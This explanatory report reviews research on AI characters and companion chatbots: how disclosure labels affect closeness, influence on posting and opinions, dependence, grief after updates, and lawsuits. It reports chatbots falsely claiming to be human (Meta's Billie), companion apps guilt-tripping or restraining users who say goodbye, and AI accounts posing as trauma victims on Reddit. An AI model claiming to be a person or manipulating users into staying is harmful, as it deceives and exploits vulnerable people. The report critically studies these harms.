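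Catherine's event differed from Wongbandue's chats with Billie in almost every respect. Skuld City is fictional, but Billie gave an address in a city where Wongbandue had once lived. Players met Catherine on a game's server, during an event with illustrations and votes, while Billie's messages appeared in Wongbandue's inbox, just above those from his family and friends. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Horwitz that putting chatbots in a space people treat as personal makes them seem more human. Anybody in Catherine's channel could see what she told other players, but Wongbandue's family first read Billie's messages the day after his fall. Catherine also turned down a date, whereas Billie asked for one. Wongbandue had not asked for the invitation, so it too may have made Billie seem to have a will of her own.

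A single case can't show which of these differences mattered most, and his confusion may have mattered more than all of them. A public setting also doesn't make a character safe. A model that speaks in the first person as Catherine could also answer "yes" to a player who sincerely asked if she was real, and some players would ask in a direct message, where nobody else could see the answer.

Four months after Wongbandue's death, Horwitz reports, Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting meetings to a Reuters reporter and assuring the reporter that they were real people. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed such claims.

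### What the label "AI" changes

Wongbandue's daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. No experiment could ethically test that directly, but several have tested whether people feel differently about a conversation partner when they know it is an AI.

Kleinert and colleagues ran two randomised studies with 492 university students in Germany. Each student spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. In the emotional version, the questions asked about things like their most treasured memory. The partner's answers had been written beforehand, either by real students or by Google's language model PaLM 2 playing fictional students.

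The second study told some of its 334 participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI. Those who thought their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.17 on average, compared with 3.72 for those who thought it was an AI. The gap is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both groups read the same sets of answers, so the wording can't explain the difference. Those who expected an AI also wrote replies about 8% shorter, which the researchers take as a sign of lower motivation.

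Labelling a conversation partner as an AI weakened the bond but did not prevent it. Closeness rose by 1.03 points during the conversation when people believed their partner was an AI and by 1.21 when they believed it was a human. When everyone thought their partner was human, people felt closer to the fictional students than to the real ones in the emotional conversations (4.48 against 3.85). The fictional students also revealed more about themselves than the real ones did, though the details were invented.

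These were short exchanges between strangers, and the researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems. The results are a poor guide to somebody in Wongbandue's condition or to fans who have followed a character for years.

Other studies also found that people respond better to replies they believe a human wrote. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one as written by a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathetic when the label said "human", but less so the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) describes a study in which people felt more heard when they believed a human had answered. With accurate labels, they felt equally heard by humans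 and AI, because the AI's replies were good enough to make up for being labelled as AI.

A chatbot can also say during a conversation that it is an AI. In *CompanionSim*, such statements lowered the chatbot's likability and people's cognitive trust in it, meaning their confidence that it is competent and reliable. The statements did not lower affective trust, which rests on emotional closeness, or how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Such reminders may therefore make a character less likable without making it seem less like a person.

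People can also come to see an AI as more empathetic while knowing that it is an AI. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) studied 52 people who chatted with a friendly AI for five days, and compared this with keeping a journal. They rated the technology's empathy at 67.8 after the chats and 51.6 after the journal, a fairly large difference (0.74 standard deviations). Their trust in AI chatbots barely differed (0.08).

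*Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of Replika and ChatGPT, all of whom knew they were using an AI. Replika's users saw their chatbot as more of a person (by 0.62 standard deviations) and had far more affective trust in it (by 1.20), but the groups hardly differed in cognitive trust (0.05). People choose which app to use, so the survey can't show whether Replika leads people to see and trust a chatbot this way or attracts people who already do.

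The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence of cause and effect because it randomly assigned the AI's manner. The researchers shifted a Llama model's activations towards or away from relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They also asked separately whether AI *seems* conscious and whether it *is* conscious, which is roughly the difference between an impression and a belief.

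After four weeks, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored 11.0 percentage points higher on the impression than people who had talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 4.9 points higher on the belief, even though they knew throughout that they were talking to an AI. Most participants still thought that AI is not truly conscious, and a single conversation had no detectable effect on the belief (0.9 points). The effect on the impression was more than twice as large as the effect on the belief, so people can find an AI lifelike without changing their minds about what it is.

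An "AI" label could hardly have prevented this shift, because it only corrects the belief that a human is typing. People can still believe that the software feels. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which most participants gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, though even an answer of 2% would count. Frequent users gave it a higher chance. The same paper cites an experiment in which a system seemed more conscious when it expressed its own emotions or reflected on its thinking, and fictional characters do both all the time. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), few researchers have directly studied what makes people see consciousness in AI.

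Users may also have a motive for believing. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that users can more easily feel understood or loved by a chatbot if they really believe it has feelings, which gives them a reason to talk themselves into the belief. On this account, make-believe could gradually turn into belief without any lie like Billie's.

Some US states require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that this will do much for people who seek out a chatbot to talk to, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026). They fear that reminders could add to the distress of isolated people, and argue that the wording and timing need care. Their paper gives their opinion and does not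 report a trial, but its first point fits the experiments, in that a reminder is most useful to people who, like Wongbandue, do not know what they are talking to.

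## How characters change what players and members do

An AI character may lead people to post more, treat each other better or worse, make different choices in a game or change their opinions, even when they know it is software. Researchers have run experiments on posting and opinions, but the evidence on how people treat each other and the choices they make in games is much weaker.

### How much people post

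David and Catherine accounted for large shares of the messages on DE's server, but there was no similar server without a character to compare it with. *GCAgent* (Meng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did have a comparison. It describes a system, built largely by employees of the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, that adds AI agents to group chats. Users create an agent by filling in a few fields and picking a voice, or choose a ready-made one. Anyone in the group can then call it by typing "@" and its name.

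Users have created more than a million agents. Of these, 97% are for entertainment or companionship, so they are fairly close to AI characters, and the rest are assistants. Meng and colleagues reported the results of an A/B test when the system had been running for about 350 days. In an A/B test, a company gives a feature to some users or groups and compares them with others that don't have it.

| Measure | Change with agents |
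|---|---|
| Messages sent | +28.80% |
| Message readership (unique viewers) | +11.07% |
| New groups created | +6.27% |
| Group activity | +4.02% |

An A/B test shows cause and effect if the feature is assigned at random. Meng and colleagues do not say how they divided the groups, how many there were or how long the test lasted, and they give no margins of error.

The researchers also do not say whether the message count includes the agents' own messages. Suppose groups without agents sent 100 messages and groups with agents sent 128.8. If each extra message from a person drew one reply from an agent, people wrote only 14.4 of the extra 28.8. They may have sent all of those to the agent and talked to each other no more than before. The rise in readership is better evidence that people became more active, since agents presumably aren't counted as viewers.

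Entertainment agents had a next-day retention rate of 25%, compared with 9% for the two assistants among the 20 most popular agents. People chose which agents to talk to, so this is only an association. Minors made up 65% of weekly active users and were nearly twice as active as adults at weekends and on holidays.

A study of VRChat, a platform where people meet as avatars in virtual reality, shows how much a bot's own messages can distort a message count. VRChat's Discord server has one support channel where members answer each other's questions and another where a bot called Kapa.ai answers them. In *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected the messages in both channels from August 2023 to June 2024. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their figures.

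| | Human support | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8,482 | 2,905 |
| Replies | 73,302 | 25,356 |
| Replies per question | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| Replies per question, without Kapa.ai's | 8.6 | 1.9 |

The two channels were equally active when Kapa.ai's replies are counted. Kapa.ai wrote 19,920 of the replies in its channel, partly because it splits each answer into three messages. Without its replies, the channel had fewer than two replies per question, and some of those were follow-ups from the person who asked.

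Threads in the human channel could also grow far longer. One technical problem drew more than 650 posts over about six months, many from people who just wanted to say they had it too. Zhang and colleagues argue that such replies still help a community by making the problem more visible and reassuring people that they are not alone. In the AI channel, most exchanges were between one person and the bot, and no answer received more than two emoji reactions. Members didn't always get help in the human channel, though. One wrote a long, careful post about a virtual finger that wouldn't point properly, and nobody replied.

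None of this shows that the bot made people less sociable. Members tended to choose Kapa.ai for short how-to questions and other people, who could also look at screenshots, for complicated problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bot with perfect answers might hinder a community by removing the need for members to help each other. To test this, researchers would need to know how much members helped each other before the bot arrived, but the human channel was only four weeks old at that point.

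Kapa.ai is also a help tool without a persona. Members who have nothing to add to a bot's instructions for resetting a password might still discuss a character's answers with each other, as Catherine's players did.

### How members treat each other

Zhang and colleagues found that members of the VRChat server wrote longer and humbler questions to people than to the bot. In the human channel, one user greeted the members, said that five earlier enquiries had gone unanswered and offered to prove their identity. In the AI channel, the same user described the problem in a few sentences and asked for a change of email address.

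A character can also try to change how people behave towards each other, as Nalo does in HoYoverse's game *Petit Planet*. Players look after a small planet with animal residents and can meet other players in a shared area called the Galactic Bazaar. They sit in particular spots there to open a chat, according to Icy Veins' *Petit Planet Is HoYoverse's Take on Animal Crossing*. Nalo, a non-player character, runs the Bazaar's café and talks with several players at once. A language model generates what she says.

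*The Algorithmic Hostess* (Xia, 2026) analyses conversations with Nalo from the game's beta test. In the first, a player says they want to pursue her romantically. Nalo replies that she has a coffee shop to look after and can't be in a relationship. When the player suggests friendship instead, she agrees, and adds that good friends help to run the coffee shop. Like Catherine, Nalo refuses in character, but she also steers the player back to working in the coffee shop.

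In the second set of examples, Nalo brings newcomers into a conversation. Player A has been teasing her, so she greets Player C with "You came just in time" and asks for help. She warns Player D that Player A is "a bad guy". Xia argues that this makes it easier for shy people to join in, because coming to the aid of a flustered shopkeeper is much simpler than thinking of an opening line in front of strangers.

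The third example is the closest to moderation. Player A mocks Player B's appearance, and Nalo tells Player A to stop joking around. When Player A responds with more sarcasm, Nalo tries to change the subject to serious business, then warns, "if you keep this up, I am going to get angry!" Nalo relies on players caring whether she is angry with them, whereas a human moderator might quote a rule or mute the offender.

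Xia calls the result "sanitized pleasure", meaning enjoyment that depends on removing conflict. In Xia's view, anxious players gain a safe place to talk, but everyone loses practice in apologising and settling arguments. Xia describes Nalo as a benevolent dictator because players have no say in the standards she enforces.

The conversations don't support all of these claims. Xia writes that Nalo makes the offending behaviour "operationally impossible", but Player A carried on after Nalo's first warning, and the example ends before showing whether the second worked. Xia did not interview players or measure their anxiety, so the benefit to shy people and the supposed loss of social skills are reasonable hypotheses, not findings.

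The way Nalo brings people together could also do harm. Calling Player A a bad guy was apparently a joke, but a newcomer may not know that. A character that entertains one member by making fun of another could teach the community to pick on that person, particularly if the model fails to detect that someone isn't enjoying the joke.

HoYoverse released *Petit Planet* for PC, iOS and Android on 4 December 2026, and a Nintendo Switch 2 version is due in 2027 (Mai, 2026, *HoYoverse launches cozy life sim Petit Planet worldwide*). Rahouadj (2026), in *P'tite Planète*, reports that the company designed the multiplayer mode for introverts, which fits Xia's reading of Nalo. In an article published the day before, Rahouadj wrote that HoYoverse does not want AI to write its characters but does use it to make some interactions more natural and personal. This is close to the compromise the Gustav Weiz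 episode suggested.

The first reactions after launch provide little evidence of whether Nalo makes players kinder. Haddick (2026), in *Players Are Saying Hoyoverse's New AI-Riddled Game Looks A Lot Like Animal Crossing*, reports that fans' response to the AI characters "has not been positive". One complaint is that the game uses conversations with the café's fox, evidently Nalo, to train HoYoverse's AI unless players switch this off. Many players were more upset by the game's resemblance to Nintendo's *Animal Crossing*. Haddick relied on social media posts from the first few days.

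Reports from the beta are not much more useful. A write-up on longform.social mentions that players got the AI barista to say odd, out-of-character things, and that opinion on the game's AI features was split. A reviewer for Pocket Tactics found the multiplayer area empty. HoYoverse could learn much more by switching off Nalo's warnings in randomly chosen cafés and comparing how often players insult or report each other there and in the other cafés.

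### What players choose in a game

There is little evidence that AI characters change players' decisions. The studies of Catherine, Neuro-sama and Nalo did not test whether a character made anyone more trusting, more cooperative or more willing to spend money.

Catherine's event shows why it is hard to tell without an experiment whether a character changes what people do. She talked to players while they were voting on her next move, so she could have swayed the vote. But even if the players who talked to her had voted differently from the rest, that might have been because they cared more about the story. Payments on Neuro-sama's channel are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because people who already like a streamer are more likely to pay.

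Song's character asked a player on Discord to come into the game. An invitation like this would be easy to test, because the program could record whether the player logged in within the next hour.

The closest measure of a choice comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial of private chats, in which participants could choose whether to say goodbye. Saying goodbye takes a few seconds of politeness and is very different from buying a costume or betraying an ally because a character asked.

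Experiments on game characters would also have to separate the character's influence from the value of its advice. Suppose an innkeeper warns that there are bandits on the north road, and 70% of players go south. Most of them would probably have gone south after reading the same warning on a signpost. If 60% of players who see the signpost go south, the character accounts for only ten percentage points. A third group, in which the innkeeper speaks prepared lines, would show whether it matters that a language model generates the words. Game companies already record what players do, so they could run such a test cheaply.

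### What people believe

Researchers know more about AI's effect on opinions, partly because of an experiment that many people think should not have been run. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments there, using accounts that passed as human. The forum's moderators made this public in April 2025, after the researchers told them.

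The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. A generic reply used only the post. For a personalised reply, a second language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Some accounts used invented identities to support their arguments, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

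In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. They also wrote that no user had said they suspected AI was behind the comments.

The experiment randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison among the three is fair, and it suggests that personal information added almost nothing. The comparison with humans is weaker because people chose which posts to answer, and many of them probably wrote only a quick remark, while the AI wrote a full argument every time. A delta also doesn't show that the new opinion lasted. The experiment did not compare replies with and without an invented identity, so it can't show whether the false backstories helped.

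The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. They considered it manipulation to pose as a trauma victim or to profile people to change their minds. They also pointed out that OpenAI had used the forum's discussions to study persuasion without experimenting on its members.

The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible, and that the public needs to know how persuasive such accounts can be. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

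Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) were open about using AI in a later experiment, *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They recruited 266 adults in the United States and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children with GPS. GPT-4o took the opposite side to the participant. One group only read an argument, a second debated privately with a chatbot for at least ten minutes, and a third debated with a chatbot that was also given their age, job, self-description and earlier answers.

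The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved on a five-point scale. They did the same for the chatbot by prompting it to rate its agreement after the debate.

| | People's average change | Model's average change |
|---|---|---|
| Written argument | 0.75 | none |
| Chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

These averages ignore direction, so a person who moved a point away from the AI's position counts the same as one who moved a point towards it. Even people who only read a text changed by 0.75 on average. The personalised debate added 0.18 to that, and the standard error of this difference, which indicates how much it would typically vary by chance, is about as large:

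√(1.08²/83 + 1.30²/82) ≈ 0.19

Here 1.08 and 1.30 are the standard deviations in the two groups (how widely people's changes varied), and 83 and 82 are the numbers of people. The difference could therefore easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, which fits these figures. They also conclude that personalisation increased the changes on both sides, but the averages give little support for this in people, whose average change differed by only 0.06 between the two chatbots. Unlike this calculation, their analysis adjusted for the topic. The group sizes in the paper add up to 249, although it gives the total as 259.

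GPT-4o shifted its position more than the people did. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together without swapping positions. GPT-4o moved further in 89 of these and the person in 36. Because GPT-4o was instructed to defend its side, this resembles persona drift. A character with fixed opinions might also give in to a persistent member. In a public channel, everybody else would then take the new opinion as the character's own.

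Both people and the model were most likely to change their position in exchanges where the participant told a personal story. The researchers did not assign people to tell stories, so the stories may not have caused the changes. Someone who volunteers a story may already be more open to discussion. The program that identified the stories was also only moderately accurate (73.3% in a check by one of the researchers).

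The two experiments' results on how easily AI changes minds seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different things. People on r/changemyview had asked strangers to argue with them, whereas Jiang and colleagues paid participants to debate an assigned topic. The average change can also be small even if a minority changed their minds completely. If 17% of people moved by two points and everyone else did not change, the average change would be only 0.34 points.

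### Would a familiar character persuade more?

Neither experiment tested a character that a community had known for weeks. Such a character would probably be more persuasive than an anonymous bot. Older persuasion research, which Jiang and colleagues draw on, found that people are influenced partly by how trustworthy a source seems, and members have had time to decide whether they trust the character. They also know why it holds its opinions. If Catherine warned players against handing their data to a large company, they would remember that Domain had once controlled her mind. A nameless bot giving the same warning could rely only on its arguments. Members may also see people they like agreeing with her in the channel.

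On the other hand, everybody knows Domain does not exist. Catherine's past is openly fictional and is not evidence about real companies, whereas the false identities on Reddit presented invented experiences as evidence about the real world. Members could dismiss her advice as easily as Neuro-sama's viewers dismiss insults. They may also find sudden campaigning by a character out of character and suspect the company behind it.

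An experiment could settle this with two characters, Ines and Marek. Researchers would recruit volunteers who know that AI generates both characters' words and who agree to join a study of persuasion. They would randomly assign each volunteer to follow either Ines's or Marek's live story for four weeks, in separate channels. Everyone would then vote on which of two charities should receive a donation, read an argument for the one they had not chosen, and vote again.

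Everyone would read each argument in the same words, but its source would vary at random. A third of the volunteers would read it from the character they had followed, a third from the other character, with a summary of that character's backstory, and a third from an unnamed bot. If the familiar character changed more votes than the unfamiliar one, the difference must come from the time spent together and not from the character, since Ines is familiar to half of the volunteers and unfamiliar to the rest. If both characters changed equally many votes, and more than the bot, a name and a backstory would be enough to add influence. A third vote a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

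The study would need many more people than most of the research on AI characters has had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who change their vote. If the bot persuades 10% and the familiar character 15%, n is about 680, or roughly 2,050 people for all three groups, more than twice as many as wrote to Catherine. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which members of the same channel do not, so the researchers would need more volunteers still and should spread them over several servers.

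## Emotional dependence, manipulation and loss

If a character can get people to write more or reconsider an opinion, some people may also come to rely on it. Emotional dependence means relying on a character for comfort or company in a way that is hard to cut back and harms other parts of life. Nearly all the research on it concerns private chats on companion apps or with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether what they have found is emotional dependence.

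### A bond, an attachment or an addiction

A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but find no proof that these bonds are attachments in the strict sense or that people suffer from a distinct addiction.

The strict criteria that Shu and colleagues describe require users to find comfort in the chatbot, suffer without it and gain confidence from it as a secure base. Comfort is the easiest of these to find evidence of. A secure base is much harder, because researchers would have to show that having the chatbot to come back to leads someone to take more risks in the rest of life, such as applying for a job.

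Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School thinks that people do form attachments to AI companions. According to a summary by D3, a Harvard research institute, he considers them "hyper attachment objects" because they answer at once, affirm constantly and rarely reject anyone. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But closeness isn't one of the criteria for attachment, and people can feel very close to a friend they would never call in a crisis.

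Researchers usually identify addiction by six signs borrowed from work on gambling and gaming. The activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more of their time, and causes conflict with other people or with work. The person also feels bad when they stop and relapses after trying to quit. Neuroscience News reports on a study of hundreds of users' experiences that found these signs in three patterns of use: long role-plays, emotional attachment to a bot as a friend or partner, and endless rounds of questions and answers. The users had chosen to post about their experiences, so the study shows that some people struggle to stop, but not how many.

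Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that there is too little evidence of damage to people's lives to speak of an AI addiction. Without such damage, the other signs are weak evidence of addiction. A reader in the middle of a long fantasy series may think about it all day, cheer up when she opens it and stay awake too late, all without needing treatment.

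The questionnaires make the dispute harder to settle. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* explains that researchers either adapt a scale for another technology, such as smartphones, or write their own. Some scales may mix emotional with practical reliance, so a student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT and a man who can't sleep until a character has wished him goodnight might get the same score. Other scales cover strong emotional attachment but leave out the signs of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, describes a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI that some researchers read as a sign of an emotional bond, though people can also feel incomplete without things they need for practical reasons, such as glasses.

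Emotional dependence on AI characters can be treated as a real problem without being called an addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, says the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder but still counts emotional dependency among the risks. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses a questionnaire that covers loss of control, distress and one-sided intimacy, and warns against treating the scores as diagnoses or as estimates of how common the problem is.

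The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* makes the most useful proposal, which is to consider whether a person can adapt when one particular companion changes or disappears. Most people who lose a good assistant switch to another. Someone who still can't work properly months later, even though an equally capable chatbot is available, has a problem regardless of what psychologists call it. The editorial calls it "AI attachment dysregulation", which is a hypothesis and not an established syndrome.

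### Do chatbots make people lonely?

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their private chats, a total of 413,509 messages. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the characters for companionship, and people who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing. The link with lower wellbeing was stronger among those who used the characters intensively, revealed a lot about themselves or had little support from other people.

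The same pattern would appear if the characters had no effect on these people's happiness but lonely people were more likely to use them. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely people take up a companion app, compared with 10% of the others. The app then has 80 lonely users and 80 others, so half of its users are lonely, compared with 14% of non-users (120 of 840). Users are three and a half times as likely to be lonely, even though the app hasn't affected them. If the app then helps 20 of its lonely users stop being lonely, 38% of its users are still lonely, so it would look harmful in a survey even though it helped.

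Lonely people probably seek out AI companions. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users and found that loneliness predicted intimacy with the AI, though how strongly varied with age and with how insecure people were in their attachments. They acknowledge that surveying people only once limits what they can say about causes. *Human 2.0?*, a review, describes another survey of people who had used AI friendship apps. Those who relied on the apps too much were lonelier and more afraid of social judgement, and also felt that the relationship did more for their wellbeing.

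Randomised trials can help separate the effects of using a chatbot from differences between the people who choose to use it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Heavy use was associated with more loneliness and less contact with other people, according to an MIT Media Lab article on the trial.

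The random assignment doesn't support the most alarming-sounding result, the one about heavy use, because the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and let participants choose how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Everyone in the trial also used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show how people would have fared without it.

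De Freitas and colleagues compared an AI companion with other ways of passing the time in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). Talking to the companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos, and it continued to do so over a week. The effects may differ over a month. In the four-week UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, people still wanted to talk to the AI, but their psychological and social health did not noticeably improve. The researchers suggest that an AI tuned for immediate appeal may keep people coming back for something it doesn't provide.

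Loneliness and chatbot use could also increase each other. The scoping review on mental health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found a link in both directions. Testing this requires measuring the same people repeatedly, which few studies do. According to RC Trust, a German research centre, Pi and Hunter reviewed 17 studies of AI companionship. Most were presented as longitudinal, but few tracked how users changed during the study rather than just comparing them before and after.

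On this evidence, companions can ease loneliness for an hour or a week, but nobody has shown a lasting benefit. Average effects may also hide opposite effects on different users, such as a lonely person who confides in a character every night and someone who uses an app casually. Casual users seem to be more common. In a survey of companion users by the MIT group, 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

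### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Influence is manipulation when it works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp looked for manipulation when users try to leave a conversation.

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, as participants in the UK trial often did. A goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave. If the chatbot's reply invites a response, politeness or curiosity may keep the user chatting.

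To find out how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, chat for a while and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used at least one manipulative tactic. The examples in this table are invented.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining that it is too early to go | "Already? We've only just started." | 34% |
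| Claiming to suffer from neglect | "I have nobody but you. Please stay." | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, why? Where are you off to?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I made you something." | 16% |
| Holding the user back | The character blocks the door | 13% |

A reply could contain more than one tactic. In a sixth, the character simply ignored the goodbye and carried on.

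PolyBuzz used these tactics in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app for improving wellbeing, never used them. With 200 farewells per app, chance could explain the gap between Replika and Character.AI but not the one between PolyBuzz and Chai.

The most common tactic, a reply such as "Already?", is also the mildest. Friends often say the same thing when someone gets up to leave, and people don't usually call it manipulation. Without those replies, the rate on the five apps is still about 25% or more, and the remaining replies include characters that beg or physically restrain the user.

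The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion and said goodbye, and the companion replied with either a neutral or a manipulative farewell. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because a neutral farewell gives people almost nothing to respond to, so a few extra messages can produce it.

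The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and to anger at the pressure, rather than to enjoyment. Even an angry reply prolonged the conversation. In a final experiment, the tactics also made people feel manipulated, more inclined to give up the app and more likely to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies provoked the worst reactions.

A company whose companion pleads with users to stay may therefore get longer conversations but lose customers. Hinting at something the user will miss also keeps people talking, but it offends them less, so competition is unlikely to eliminate it. The experiments also don't show how these tactics affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Such a user could be much harder to annoy, or much easier to make feel guilty.

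### Who wrote the plea to stay?

Outsiders can't tell why a character wrote "Please don't leave me". But some messages are clearly the company's work rather than the character's, such as the "guilt-tripping" messages that Neuroscience News says appear when people try to delete their accounts.

A plea in the middle of a chat could instead come from how the character was written. On Character.AI, users write the characters, and many popular ones are jealous or obsessive. A language model that convincingly plays a possessive boyfriend will object when the user wants to go to bed, even if nobody at the company has thought about how characters respond to goodbyes.

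The company can also cause the behaviour without scripting it. If it trains or selects models by how long users keep talking, it will favour models that make leaving awkward. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists such misaligned objectives among the likely causes of harm, but presents these links as hypotheses for others to test.

De Freitas and colleagues recorded the apps' replies, which aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave, but its personas and purpose also differ from those of the other apps. A better comparison would run the same jealous persona on a plain model and on each company's system. Any extra pleading on a company's system would then come from that company's instructions or training.

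The remedy depends on where the manipulation comes from. A company can quickly delete a manipulative notice, but retraining a model for a goal other than long sessions costs money and may reduce revenue. Jealous personas are the most difficult case, because many users chose the character for its jealousy and read its plea to stay as part of the story. Even then, the character could let users leave when their goodbye is real and not part of the story, much as Big sis Billie should have stepped out of character when Thongbue Wongbandue asked whether she was real.

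### Grief after an update

People can also lose a character they rely on. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected paying adults outside Italy, some of whom felt rejected by their companion. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

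In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes for the Harvard Gazette how De Freitas and colleagues used both events as natural experiments. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, posted in the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
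| Loss-related posts that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss increased on both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", which is not how people usually complain about software. Posts about mental health used words like "depressed" and "can't cope". De Freitas stresses that such words are not clinical assessments and that people who post on Reddit tend to be heavy users.

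The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, as one would expect from an app that sells intimacy. But OpenAI had also announced GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika withdrew, overnight, a feature that some people had paid for. Part of the anger may have been ordinary customer frustration.

A rise in the share of negative posts after a bad update can overstate how much sadder each user became, because the update prompts people who rarely post to speak up, while contented users have nothing new to report. To measure grief directly, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an update, and few companies give them enough notice.

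Still, people used the language of loss after two quite different changes, including users of an assistant that had not been sold as a companion. This is the best evidence so far for separation distress, one of the criteria for attachment. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and isn't harmful in itself. He thinks the danger is that users become vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

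### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had taken his own life after months of intimate private conversations with its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reports that the lawsuit was the first of its kind. Garcia alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform had caused her son's breakdown and death. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had funded the company.

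Other families later sued too, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which has no fictional persona. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the characters had caused the deaths.

A lawsuit presents one side of a case, and families only sue after the worst outcomes. Researchers therefore can't tell from these cases how often characters harm teenagers or how many teenagers they help. They also can't know how a young person's life would have gone without the app. But they can investigate a question the cases raise about how a character responds when a user in a crisis talks about getting help.

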